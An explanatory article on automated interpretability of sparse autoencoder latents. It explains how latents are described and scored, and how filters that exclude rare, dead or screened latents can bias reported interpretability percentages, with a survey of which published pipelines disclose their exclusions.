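# How choosing which learned features to explain changes interpretability claims

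## What are latents, and how does a program explain them?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks trained to break a larger network's internal state into parts that a person can read. They are among the main tools of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The parts are called latents, and one SAE may contain millions of them, far too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore use language models to write a short description of each latent and test how well it fits. They usually report the result as an average score or as the percentage of latents that count as interpretable. Most groups first leave out some latents, such as those that never fired, fired nearly everywhere, or responded to a single word. A rule for leaving latents out is a filter. It differs from random sampling, which gives every latent an equal chance of inspection,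 and it can change the percentage even when the network stays the same.

### Activations and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, from which the next layer computes a new list. Researchers first looked for meaning in individual neurons, the hidden units inside each layer, but many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them with overlapping groups of neurons. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted mix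 of neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time will miss it.

Several researchers disputed this explanation in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. The essay estimates that in one open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. A technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that most neurons have a single dominant function, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In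 *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) takes the opposing side, reporting that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons on each token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact. The outcome will affect how much anyone needs SAEs, but it won't solve the counting problem, because the 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes.

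### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. With simpler letters than theirs, the encoder is

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

and the decoder is

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation vector, a list of *d* numbers. The SAE first subtracts *b*, a learned vector that centres the input. It then multiplies the result by the encoder matrix *E*, which has one row for each of the *n* latents, to get a number for how well the input matches each latent's pattern. The vector *c* holds a learned offset for each latent, which sets how good the match must be for the latent to activate. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, giving *z*, the list of latent activations. A latent "fires" on a token when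 its entry in *z* is above zero. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is the direction that one latent contributes. To get *x̂*, the rebuilt activation, the SAE adds up the columns of the firing latents, each multiplied by its latent's activation, and then adds *b* back.

Training reduces the squared difference between *x̂* and *x*, while a penalty on the sum of *z* keeps most latents at zero. Gao and colleagues favour a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. Neither objective measures whether a latent matches a concept that a person would recognise, so researchers have to check this afterwards.

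The full set of latents in one SAE is its dictionary, and many papers call the latents "features". Dictionaries are large. For example, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Only a small fraction of the latents are active on any token. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30 to 66 are active per token, depending on the layer.

### From a latent to an explanation

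Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, automates the checking. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls it the current standard for labelling SAE latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, using the example of a latent that fires on phrases about going back.

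The program first runs the language model over a large body of text and records where each latent fired and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, split into stretches of 256 tokens. The example latent fired in fragments such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".

The program then chooses 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, to show to a language model called the explainer. This choice affects the result considerably. Passages with the strongest activations tend to produce a clear description that misses the weaker activations. For one latent, they led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect. A wider sample added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the description, and accuracy on the scoring passages rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest passages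 led to a clear description about food and leftovers (0.89), while the wider sample led to a confused one about prepositions and articles (0.54).

The explainer, here Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives the passages with markers around the tokens where the latent fires and the strength of each activation listed underneath. For the example latent, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return", followed by some variants such as reversals.

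Finally, a second model, the scorer, gets the description and a shuffled batch of other passages without their activations. It has to mark which passages should make the latent fire. In the illustration, one passage contains "We needed to go back" and another is about a baritone. The full test uses 100 passages on which the latent fired, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it did not. The explainer sees none of these passages, so a description cannot score well merely by repeating what the explainer saw.

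### Three ways to score an explanation

In detection, the task just described, the scorer judges whether a whole passage contains anything that fires the latent. With equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. EleutherAI tried the method in a 2024 blog post with 50 firing passages and 20 non-firing ones. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which keeps chance at 0.5 even when the groups differ in size. Some researchers prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a firing passage gets a higher rating than a non-firing one and is also 0.5 by chance.

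Fuzzing applies the test to single tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Chance performance is again 0.5 for balanced accuracy or AUC.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised simulation, an older scoring method, in 2023 for neurons. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation *r* between predicted and real activations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama costs $588 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation.

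They also measured chance by pairing latents with random explanations, which gave a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Genuine explanations of the Gemma latents reached medians of 0.74 and 0.76, about halfway from chance to a perfect score. A pipeline can also skip the explanation. In the intruder task from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Human judges averaged 65% over 56 latents, compared with 20% for chance.

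Fuzzing can give a high score to an explanation that identifies the right kind of token but misses the context in which the latent fires. One Gemma latent fires on verbs in sentences like "This is needed because", and its explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, a little worse than guessing. When "is" was marked, the scorer could confirm that it was a linking verb. When the passage was unmarked, the scorer could not tell whether the latent would fire, because so many sentences contain such a verb.

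The evidence on how far to trust fuzzing is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that, across 81 explanations, fuzzing scores correlated better with human ratings than detection scores did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.59). But in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the corpus, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanations in turn, and found that fuzzing scores for individual latents were unreliable under every change. They advise against using fuzzing alone. Detection was the most stable of their measures, though changing the corpus or sample also affected it.

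Detection has its own weakness, because it can miss explanations that are too broad. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", but the explanation names only the word "stop". Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random non-firing passage will rarely contain "stop", and the test will rarely include the cases that would show the explanation is too broad. *Automated Interpretability*, EleutherAI's documentation for Delphi, now lists an option to use "hard negatives", which are non-firing passages that resemble the firing ones.

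### Where latents drop out

A latent can drop out of this process at several points. The earliest is before caching, when the researcher decides how many latents to examine and on what text. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by diffusion, evaluated at most 1,000 latents per SAE. Such a cap does little harm if the latents are chosen at random. The choice of corpus can do more, because a latent that never fires on the corpus has no activations to explain. In the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE, 15% of latents never fired on the RedPajama sample, but only 1% never fired on the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

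Other latents fire but are excluded because they have too few examples, since the pipeline needs some passages for explaining and more for scoring. Van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring ten firing passages cut the number of latents they could evaluate in Apertus-8B by 51%. Their corpus was small, at about 320,000 tokens, and a longer one would presumably have kept many of them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards any latent that has no activations left once its strongest ones are set aside for the explainer, and it caches spare candidates so that each group still reaches 100. This loss is easy to overlook because the sample size stays the same however many latents are discarded.

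A frequency limit excludes latents even when there are passages in which they fire. *DLM-Scope* set a minimum of 15 estimated activations over 5 million tokens. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, set an upper limit as well as a lower one. It drew 150 latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and 141 of them passed a further density screen. It avoided more frequent latents because almost none of those in an earlier trial were crisply interpretable. This range is defensible for the paper's purpose, which was to test whether stable latents are also easier to interpret. But the percentage of latents found interpretable in this range would very likely be too high as an estimate for the whole dictionary.

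Some filters are based on the tokens that activate a latent. In its blog post, EleutherAI suggested screening out latents that a simple rule already describes. It selected latents with twenty or fewer distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then put one of those tokens among 19 random ones to see whether the latent still fired. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial portion did.

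The last point at which latents can be excluded is after their explanations are scored. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) used Delphi to generate several candidate explanations for each latent and kept the best one only if it cleared a quality threshold. This is a sensible way to build a list of usable labels, but an average score over those labels leaves out the failures.

How much any of these exclusions changes a published figure depends on how many latents it removes and how they would have scored. A reader who learns that most latents in an SAE are interpretable therefore still needs to know which latents were counted.

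## How does leaving latents out change a reported percentage?

Survey statisticians have long calculated how much people who don't respond bias a survey's results, and almost the same arithmetic applies to excluded latents.

### The size of the error

Coverage, written *c*, is the share of the dictionary that is still eligible for explanation after filtering. The pass rate is the share of scored latents that reach a stated threshold. Call it *p*ₖ for the latents that researchers kept and *p*ₑ for those they excluded, supposing that someone had scored those too. The pass rate for the whole dictionary, *p*, is a weighted average of the two:

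*p* = *c* *p*ₖ + (1 − *c*) *p*ₑ

A paper that scores only the kept latents reports *p*ₖ as its headline figure. Subtracting *p* from *p*ₖ gives the error in treating that figure as the rate for the whole dictionary:

*p*ₖ − *p* = (1 − *c*)(*p*ₖ − *p*ₑ)

Leaving latents out shifts the reported percentage by the share of latents excluded times the difference in pass rates between the kept and excluded latents. The percentage is too high if the excluded latents would have passed less often than the kept ones, and too low if they would have passed more often. If both groups would have passed equally often, the percentage is correct regardless of how many latents are excluded. *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics* (Bose, 2001) gives the same formula for surveys, with nonrespondents in place of excluded latents. The Center requires an analysis of possible bias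 whenever a survey's response rate falls below 70%.

Usually nobody has scored the excluded latents, so *p*ₑ is unknown. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* is a useful exception, because its researchers scored all 141 latents in their panel and then asked what various filters would have done. A latent passed if a language model got the intruder task right at least half the time. Seventeen latents passed, or 12.1%. (The threshold matters too: 61 would have passed if they had only needed to beat guessing by a statistically significant margin.)

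One of the filters used stability, which measures how closely a latent reappears when researchers train the SAE again from a different random start. Nine of the 17 latents above the stability cutoff passed (53%), compared with eight of the 124 below it (6.5%). The filter would have excluded 88% of the panel, and the pass rates differ by 46.5 percentage points, so the formula gives an error of 41 points, which is the difference between 53% and the full panel's rate of 12.1%. The researchers wanted to know where to spend their evaluation budget, and the filter is good for that purpose because the latents it keeps pass much more often. They did not present 53% as the rate for the panel.

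A different filter would have lowered the percentage, so filters don't always make an SAE look better. In 25 of the latents, at least half of the firing positions held the same amino acid, which makes them the protein counterpart of latents that respond to a single word. Fourteen of these passed. Only three of the other 116 latents did, so leaving out the 25 would lower the percentage from 12.1% to 2.6%. The drop may have more to do with the test than with the latents, since a simple rule that looked only at the marked amino acids also passed 16 of the 17 latents that passed.

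### When nobody has scored the excluded latents

With *p*ₑ unknown, the most cautious approach is to try both extremes. If every excluded latent would have failed, *p*ₑ is 0; if every one would have passed, it is 1. The true rate therefore lies in the range

*c* *p*ₖ ≤ *p* ≤ *c* *p*ₖ + (1 − *c*)

The lower end of the range is the explained share, the part of the whole dictionary that researchers have shown to have a passing explanation. The range is as wide as the share of latents they excluded, 1 − *c*. For example, van der Ben and colleagues excluded 51% of their latents by requiring ten examples, and that step alone made the range 51 points wide.

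Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives this range for any random sample with missing outcomes. Economists call the general approach partial identification. Researchers use the data and credible assumptions to narrow a quantity to a range, then report the range instead of choosing a point inside it. Manski began analyzing the approach formally in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran had already used worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953, but abandoned them because they were often so conservative.

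Cochran's complaint also applies to latents. Someone who had scored only the 17 stable latents in the Boltz-1 panel could have concluded only that the rate for all 141 lay between 6.4% and 94.3%. That range includes the true figure of 12.1% but rules out few other values. Manski's answer is that a wide range accurately describes what the data alone can establish, and that any narrower range depends on assumptions, which researchers should defend. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range.

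If an SAE's excluded latents would pass no more often than the kept ones, the reported percentage is an upper limit for the whole SAE. This assumption seems reasonable for latents that fire too rarely to describe well, but it would have failed for the amino-acid latents. Anyone who quotes the reported percentage as a fact about the whole SAE is making a much stronger assumption, usually without mentioning it, that the excluded latents would pass exactly as often as the kept ones.

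### An illustrative example

Take an invented SAE with 10,000 latents. On the test corpus, 1,000 never fire, 2,000 fire too rarely for the pipeline, and 50 are dense, meaning that they fire on a large share of all tokens. The pipeline excludes all of these and scores the remaining 6,950. Of those, 80%, or 5,560, have a passing explanation. The headline is 80%, but the possible rates for larger groups are quite different:

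| Latents counted | Number | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the pipeline | 6,950 | 80% | 80% |
| All that fire | 9,000 | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| Whole dictionary | 10,000 | 55.6% | 86.1% |

The lowest rates count only the 5,560 latents shown to pass. The highest rates also count every excluded latent as a pass. This is generous in the last row, because it assumes that all 1,000 silent latents would fire on some other text and be interpretable.

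Among the latents that fire, everything depends on the 2,050 that the pipeline excluded. If half of them would have passed, the true rate is 73.2%, and the headline is almost 7 points too high. If 90% would have passed, the true rate is 82.3%, and the headline is slightly too low. The filters also differ greatly in how much they could matter. The 50 dense latents can move the rate among firing latents by at most 0.6 points, while the 2,000 rare ones can move it by 22. (Dense latents would count for far more if each latent were weighted by how often it fires.)

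### Comparing two SAEs

Unequal coverage can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a study keeps 90% of SAE A's latents and 70% of those pass, while it keeps 60% of SAE B's latents and 85% of those pass. B's reported percentage is 15 points higher, but A has passing explanations for 63% of all its latents and B for only 51%.

The explained share shows how much of each dictionary researchers can already describe, and A's is higher. B could still be the more interpretable SAE, because it has many more unscored latents. A's true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, and B's anywhere from 51% to 91%. If the excluded latents would pass at the same rate in both SAEs, B has the higher true rate whenever that shared rate is above 40%.

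A filter changed a comparison in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by Tian, Tian and Hu (2025). They measured a latent's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on new passages that a language model writes to resemble the latent's examples. Their pipeline cut the original examples to short snippets, and many latents no longer fired on their own snippets. They therefore kept only latents that fired on at least 90% of their snippets, so that a low sensitivity score would reflect the latent and not the cutting.

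Across 112 SAEs, this step removed 35.6% of the latents and raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983. The error formula also applies to averages, and it implies that the excluded latents averaged roughly 0.55. The filter also removed most of the differences between SAEs. The averages for the various designs and sizes ranged from 0.57 to 0.92 before filtering and from 0.978 to 0.987 afterwards. On the small language model Pythia-160M, a design called Matryoshka averaged 0.817 and another called JumpReLU averaged 0.869 before filtering, but the two were level afterwards. The short snippets, which were the reason for the filter, may have caused some of the original differences. Still, a reader who saw only the filtered averages would have little reason to think that the design mattered.

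Coverage also fell as SAEs grew. In a second group of SAEs, Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of latents at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. Their main finding is that wider SAEs are less sensitive, with averages of 0.92 to 0.94 at the smaller width and 0.85 to 0.87 at the larger. Unequal coverage probably doesn't explain the decline. If the excluded latents were less sensitive here too, excluding them raised the average most for the widest SAEs, and the real decline is steeper than the published one. The trend also held at every cutoff they tried.

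### Sampling, scope and selection

Researchers can have good reasons to leave latents out, and the effect on the reported percentage depends on how they choose which ones to keep. Random sampling adds noise but no bias. The standard error of a pass rate *p* from *n* randomly chosen latents is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 latents and a rate of 80%, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points either way, and quadrupling the sample halves it. A group that can explain only 1,000 latents out of a million therefore loses little precision if it chooses them at random.

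A larger sample does not reduce the uncertainty about latents that a filter has removed. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 latents from a million-latent SAE, and 2,061 remained after filtering. Of these, 1,347 (65%, with a sampling margin of about two points) had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Those 1,347 are 13.5% of the 10,000 latents drawn, but the share could be as high as 92.9% if every excluded latent would also have scored at least 0.9. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tops up its sample with spare candidates, which does not reduce this uncertainty because every replacement has also passed the filter.

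A large sample can still mislead if it is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two online surveys with official figures for the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week and the other about 75,000. By May 2021, the first overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and the second by 14. Because the samples were so large, the margins of error were tiny, which made the wrong estimates look precise.

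Stating which latents a percentage covers also avoids bias, because it makes the claim smaller. The truth of "80% of the latents that fired at least 100 times on this corpus have a passing explanation" doesn't depend on any other latent. That may be all a reader needs, for example to study a model's common behaviours. The statement has to include the corpus, though, because the corpus affects which latents fire. Of 300 candidates that van der Ben and colleagues sampled from one SAE, 258 fired on their sample of the Pile but only 215 on their sample of Wikipedia.

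Whether researchers choose the scope before or after seeing results also matters. The Boltz-1 study chose its range of firing frequencies after an earlier design had found no effect of stability. Its appendix warns that the stability results come from a range chosen with knowledge of where stability helps, so readers can allow for that. Manski objects more broadly that researchers often narrow the scope to get a precise answer and end up answering a question nobody asked. For instance, economists who cannot credibly estimate a policy's effect on everyone may estimate it for a subgroup that is easier to study. With SAEs, the equivalent risk is that other people will quote a careful statement about frequent latents as a claim about "the model's features".

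Leaving latents out biases a claim about the whole dictionary when the selection depends on a property related to the score. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a similar problem with surveys of volunteering. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so the surveys overstate how common volunteering is. The overstatement persists within demographic groups, so the usual reweighting by traits such as age and sex can't correct it. Selecting latents by how often they fire could bias a reported percentage in the same way if firing frequency affects how easy a latent is to explain.

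Low coverage doesn't necessarily make a headline percentage wrong. The National Research Council also cites an experiment in which a survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one with a 50% response rate gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 77 of 84 comparisons. But we can't tell from the kept cases alone how much leaving out the others changed the percentage.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when analysts may ignore the process that made data go missing. In the simplest situation, data are missing completely at random, meaning that every case is equally likely to be missing (*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*). A filter breaks this condition by design. Rubin's weaker condition, "missing at random", allows the chance of being missing to depend on things the analyst has observed. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that analysts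 generally cannot test whether it holds. A frequency cutoff formally satisfies this weaker condition, since researchers know how often each latent fired. But to correct for frequency, they would need scores for some latents at every frequency, and a hard cutoff leaves no scores below it. They can therefore estimate scores for the rare latents only by extrapolating from more common ones.

Researchers can address this directly by scoring a random sample of the excluded latents, much as survey researchers follow up a random sample of nonrespondents. In the illustrative SAE, suppose researchers scored 200 of the 2,050 excluded latents that fire and half passed. The estimate for all firing latents would be 73.2%, with a margin of about 1.6 points from the follow-up sample, compared with a range of almost 23 points without it. Scoring can be inexpensive. Judging all 141 latents in the Boltz-1 study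 cost $28.76, and the study estimated roughly $420 for the full dictionary of 2,048. A shortage of examples is a harder problem. For latents that fire too rarely, researchers would first have to run the model over more text, and they still couldn't score a latent that never fired.

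## What do published pipelines leave out, and do they say so?

Papers on SAEs usually give their rule for excluding latents, but most do not report how many latents it removed, which readers need to know to calculate coverage.

The omission appears in quite different kinds of work. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 200 SAEs through the same eight tests, including automated interpretability. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trains SAEs on medical text alone and compares them with general-purpose ones. Two papers change which layer of the language model an SAE reads. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which adds a small router that picks a layer for each token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) picks the layer that most influences the model's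 next prediction. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction, without example passages. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to find out what the separate parts of a large model specialise in.

The table compares their settings with those of Delphi, *DLM-Scope* and *Beyond a Bag of Features*. "None listed" means the description of the evaluation gives no such rule.

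| Source | How it draws latents | Minimum activity | Rule for frequent or single-token latents | Number excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI (Delphi's example run) | First 100 by index | None listed | None listed | Not listed among the outputs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Sample of 1,000 | "Non-dead" on 2 million tokens | None listed | Not given with the settings |
| *DLM-Scope* | Up to 1,000 | 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens | None listed | Not given with the settings |
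| O'Neill and colleagues | Up to 1,000 | 250 examples in 49 million tokens | None listed | Not given with the settings |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | Up to 100 per group, with spares | Some activation outside the strongest positions | None listed | Not given with the settings |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 at random from those that pass | Four contexts with activation above 15, in 10 million tokens | At most two contexts per token | Number kept is given |
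| Zeng and colleagues | 100 at random | Same as RouteSAE | Same as RouteSAE | Number kept is given |
| Meng and colleagues | Random and low-index test sets | None listed; a judge screens the explanations | None listed | Not in the main text |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Up to 2,000 at random per expert | At least one expert must be a main contributor | None listed | Yes: 4% to 14%, depending on the layer |

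None of the nine pipelines lists an upper limit on firing frequency, unlike the Boltz-1 study, so dense latents stay eligible. RouteSAE and ScopeSAE, which have the strictest activity screen, are also among the most open about how many latents it removes, because they present the number that pass as a result in its own right.

### Minimum counts

A minimum count means little without the number of tokens behind it. The 250 examples that O'Neill and colleagues require look far stricter than the 15 activations in *DLM-Scope*, but O'Neill and colleagues also ran almost ten times as much text. Per million tokens, the two minimums come to about 5 examples and 3 activations. (The units differ a little, since one example is a passage that may contain several activations.)

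The word "dead" is also unclear. *DLM-Scope* calls its rule a filter for dead latents, but the rule also removes rare ones, such as a latent that fires 14 times in the sample. Karvonen and colleagues sample "non-dead" latents, but their list of settings doesn't give the minimum number of activations for a latent to count as non-dead. The number removed also depends on the corpus, so readers can infer little about coverage from either label.

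The choice of text matters most when a study compares two SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues tested their medical SAEs on the same collection of about 50 million tokens they had used for training. They used the same medical text to test the comparison SAEs, from Google's Gemma Scope, which Google had trained on general data. A Gemma Scope latent for JavaScript, for example, would hardly ever reach the minimum of 250 examples in a set of medical exam questions, so the minimum probably removed many more of the general SAE's latents than of the medical one's. The comparison still suits the paper's own question of which SAE describes medical text better, but without the number of latents excluded from each SAE, readers can't tell how much of either dictionary the scores cover.

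The filter may have affected the groups compared in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. The researchers scored latents that stopped firing when a noun gained an adjective, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", latents that kept firing, and a control group drawn at random from the dictionary. The rule against latents that fire only at their strongest positions probably discarded more of the controls, because latents drawn at random are likely to be rarer than latents that fired on a short, ordinary prompt, as those in the first two groups had. The three groups scored about the same, with the latents that stopped firing slightly lower, and the researchers treat that difference as weak evidence.

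### Silent exclusion in Delphi

Users of a shared tool inherit its exclusions, sometimes without knowing it. Lucia Quirke, a contributor to Delphi, wrote in a public comment that to the best of her knowledge the pipeline "silently excluded" all dead latents. She linked a newly submitted code change that would log them more clearly, and added that different levels of dead latents probably affect the score. She was replying to someone comparing SAE designs, the kind of work in which this problem does the most harm.

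Zeng and colleagues found that 97.0% of the latents in a TopK SAE fired at least once on their evaluation text, compared with only 29.0% in an SAE with the older ReLU design. A pipeline that dropped the dead latents without saying so would average over nearly all of the first dictionary and less than a third of the second, but report two scores that look directly comparable. Dead latents could also change the score because when most of a dictionary never fires, the few latents that do fire have to represent everything and may become harder to describe.

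EleutherAI's documentation for Delphi now lists F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), confusion matrices and histograms of accuracy as outputs of a default run. It does not list a count of dead latents or give a default for the minimum number of examples, so anyone who wants to report coverage from a Delphi run has to find both elsewhere.

### Taking the first latents by index

The example command in Delphi's documentation explains the first 100 latents of a dictionary of about 32,000. In most SAEs, this is as good as drawing 100 at random, because the order of the latents is arbitrary unless someone sorted them after training. If latent 7 swaps places with latent 5,000, along with the encoder row, offset and decoder column of each, the SAE still adds up the same directions with the same strengths, so the rebuilt activation *x̂* and the training loss do not change. Training also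 starts from random values, so nothing favours one position over another. The sample is still small, so a pass rate of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Matryoshka SAEs break this symmetry on purpose. Their designers wanted broad concepts and narrow ones to sit in different parts of the dictionary, so they divided the latents into nested groups and made each group rebuild the activation without help from the latents after it. Leaving out the sparsity terms, the loss is

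‖*x* − *x̂*₁‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*₂‖² + … + ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

where *x̂*₁ uses only the first group of latents, *x̂*₂ uses the first two groups, and *x̂*ₘ uses all of them. A latent in the first group contributes to every term, while one in the last group contributes only to the final term. Early latents therefore come under pressure to capture whatever is most useful on its own, which tends to mean common and general patterns. The first 100 latents of such an SAE would be a sample of its most general ones.

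Meng and colleagues provide evidence that position matters in practice. They used Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection from Google DeepMind that uses the Matryoshka objective, and measured how often their model's explanation of a latent agreed with the one on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such explanations. In all twelve SAEs with 262,000 latents, agreement was higher for low-index latents than for latents drawn from the whole dictionary. The gap was widest for the largest model, where the best version scored 80.5% on 200 low-index latents and 56.1% on 1,000 latents from the whole dictionary. Sampling error accounts for only a few points of that gap.

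However, the difference reversed on a narrower SAE with 65,000 latents at the same layer of the same model, where the low-index latents did worse, at 56.5% against 65.9%. Meng and colleagues had trained their model only on the wider SAE, which may have contributed to the reversal. They had also screened both sets of latents for good explanations beforehand, and they measured agreement with Neuronpedia, which differs from Delphi's detection score. So a Delphi user cannot infer from these figures how far, or in which direction, a result from the first 100 latents would be off. Delphi also accepts an explicit list of latents, so a user can easily avoid the problem by supplying one drawn at random.

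### Screens that resemble the result

A filter changes a score most when it selects for something close to what the score measures. The evaluation of RouteSAE is a clear example. Shi and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B over 10 million tokens and kept a passage for a latent only if the latent's activation exceeded 15. They grouped these passages by the token that activated the latent, kept the two strongest for each token, and dropped any latent with fewer than four passages. They then drew 100 latents per SAE from the thousands that remained. GPT-4o read each latent's passages and scored the latent from 1 to 5.

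The screen had a sensible purpose, because earlier studies often kept only the single strongest passage for each latent, which left many latents that nobody could interpret. But the screen also raises the score. In the RouteSAE paper's results, fewer latents passed at higher activation thresholds, and the average score went up. The paper uses a threshold of 15 as a compromise between the number of latents and their quality. RouteSAE's average score, which was above 4.4 at every sparsity level, is thus partly a result of that choice.

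The passage rule may also be a hidden filter on token-identity latents. If the pipeline keeps at most two passages per token before checking for the minimum of four, it excludes any latent that fires on only one token, however often it fires. To pass, a latent would need to fire on at least two different tokens, such as "Olympic" and "Olympics".

Zeng and colleagues apply the same screen to ScopeSAE and report that 5,319 of the 16,384 latents in its dictionary pass. They call these latents "interpretable", but at that stage no person or language model has read any passages, and the label means only that the latent fires strongly in enough places. The screen removes 68% of the dictionary. Almost all of the removed latents, about 11,000, were alive, since 99.8% of ScopeSAE's latents fired at least once.

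ScopeSAE's average score was 4.44 across 100 latents, which Zeng and colleagues describe only as a random sample. If they drew these from the screened latents, as Shi and colleagues did, the range from the previous section applies. The average for the whole dictionary could then be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.8, because the unscored latents could average anything from 1 to 5.

The threshold also makes comparisons between designs less reliable, because an activation of 15 need not mean the same thing in two SAEs. RouteSAE multiplies each activation vector by the router's probability for the chosen layer before encoding it, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Crosscoder, which encodes every layer separately, kept only about 200 latents at this threshold, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a lower one would probably suit it better. They scored 100 latents from each design, which was about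 half of those Crosscoder kept but less than a fortieth of those RouteSAE kept.

Even the number of features that pass the threshold is hard to reproduce. Shi and colleagues found over 4,000 for RouteSAE and over 3,000 for a TopK SAE. Zeng and colleagues trained both designs on the same language model and used the same threshold, but found 2,784 for RouteSAE and 2,916 for the TopK SAE, which reverses the order. They attribute this to the router, which in their version selected a single layer 99.4% of the time and so made RouteSAE close to an ordinary SAE. Shi and colleagues had found that the router's selections were spread across layers.

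These scores are GPT-4o's ratings of how coherent the strongest passages of strongly firing latents are. Shi and colleagues compared its scores with human ones for 100 latents and found that most differed by less than two points. This makes gross errors less of a concern, but it is less reassuring about a gap as small as the 0.19 points between ScopeSAE and RouteSAE at the sparsity level that Zeng and colleagues highlight, although the order held at every level they tried. The scores don't measure whether an explanation predicts where a latent will fire, because the evaluation has no test on unseen passages. They also leave out weak activations, which in Paulo and colleagues' examples could change an explanation completely.

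### Screening the explanations

Meng and colleagues filtered the explanations directly. They needed good explanations to train their model, but those on Neuronpedia are based on each latent's strongest examples and vary a lot in reliability. So they had a language model judge each candidate on whether the examples shared a coherent pattern, and whether the explanation was specific and consistently supported by the examples. Latents that passed went into the training set or the test sets, some of which used a stricter standard.

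The best version agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3% of 1,000 test latents that met the ordinary standard. This figure measures how often the model can recover an explanation from a decoder direction when a good explanation already exists. That is reasonable, because disagreement with a bad explanation would prove nothing. Meng and colleagues note that agreement does not make an explanation correct, since the model and Neuronpedia could both be wrong. The figure does not measure the share of latents that have a clear meaning, because the judge decided which ones did before the test began.

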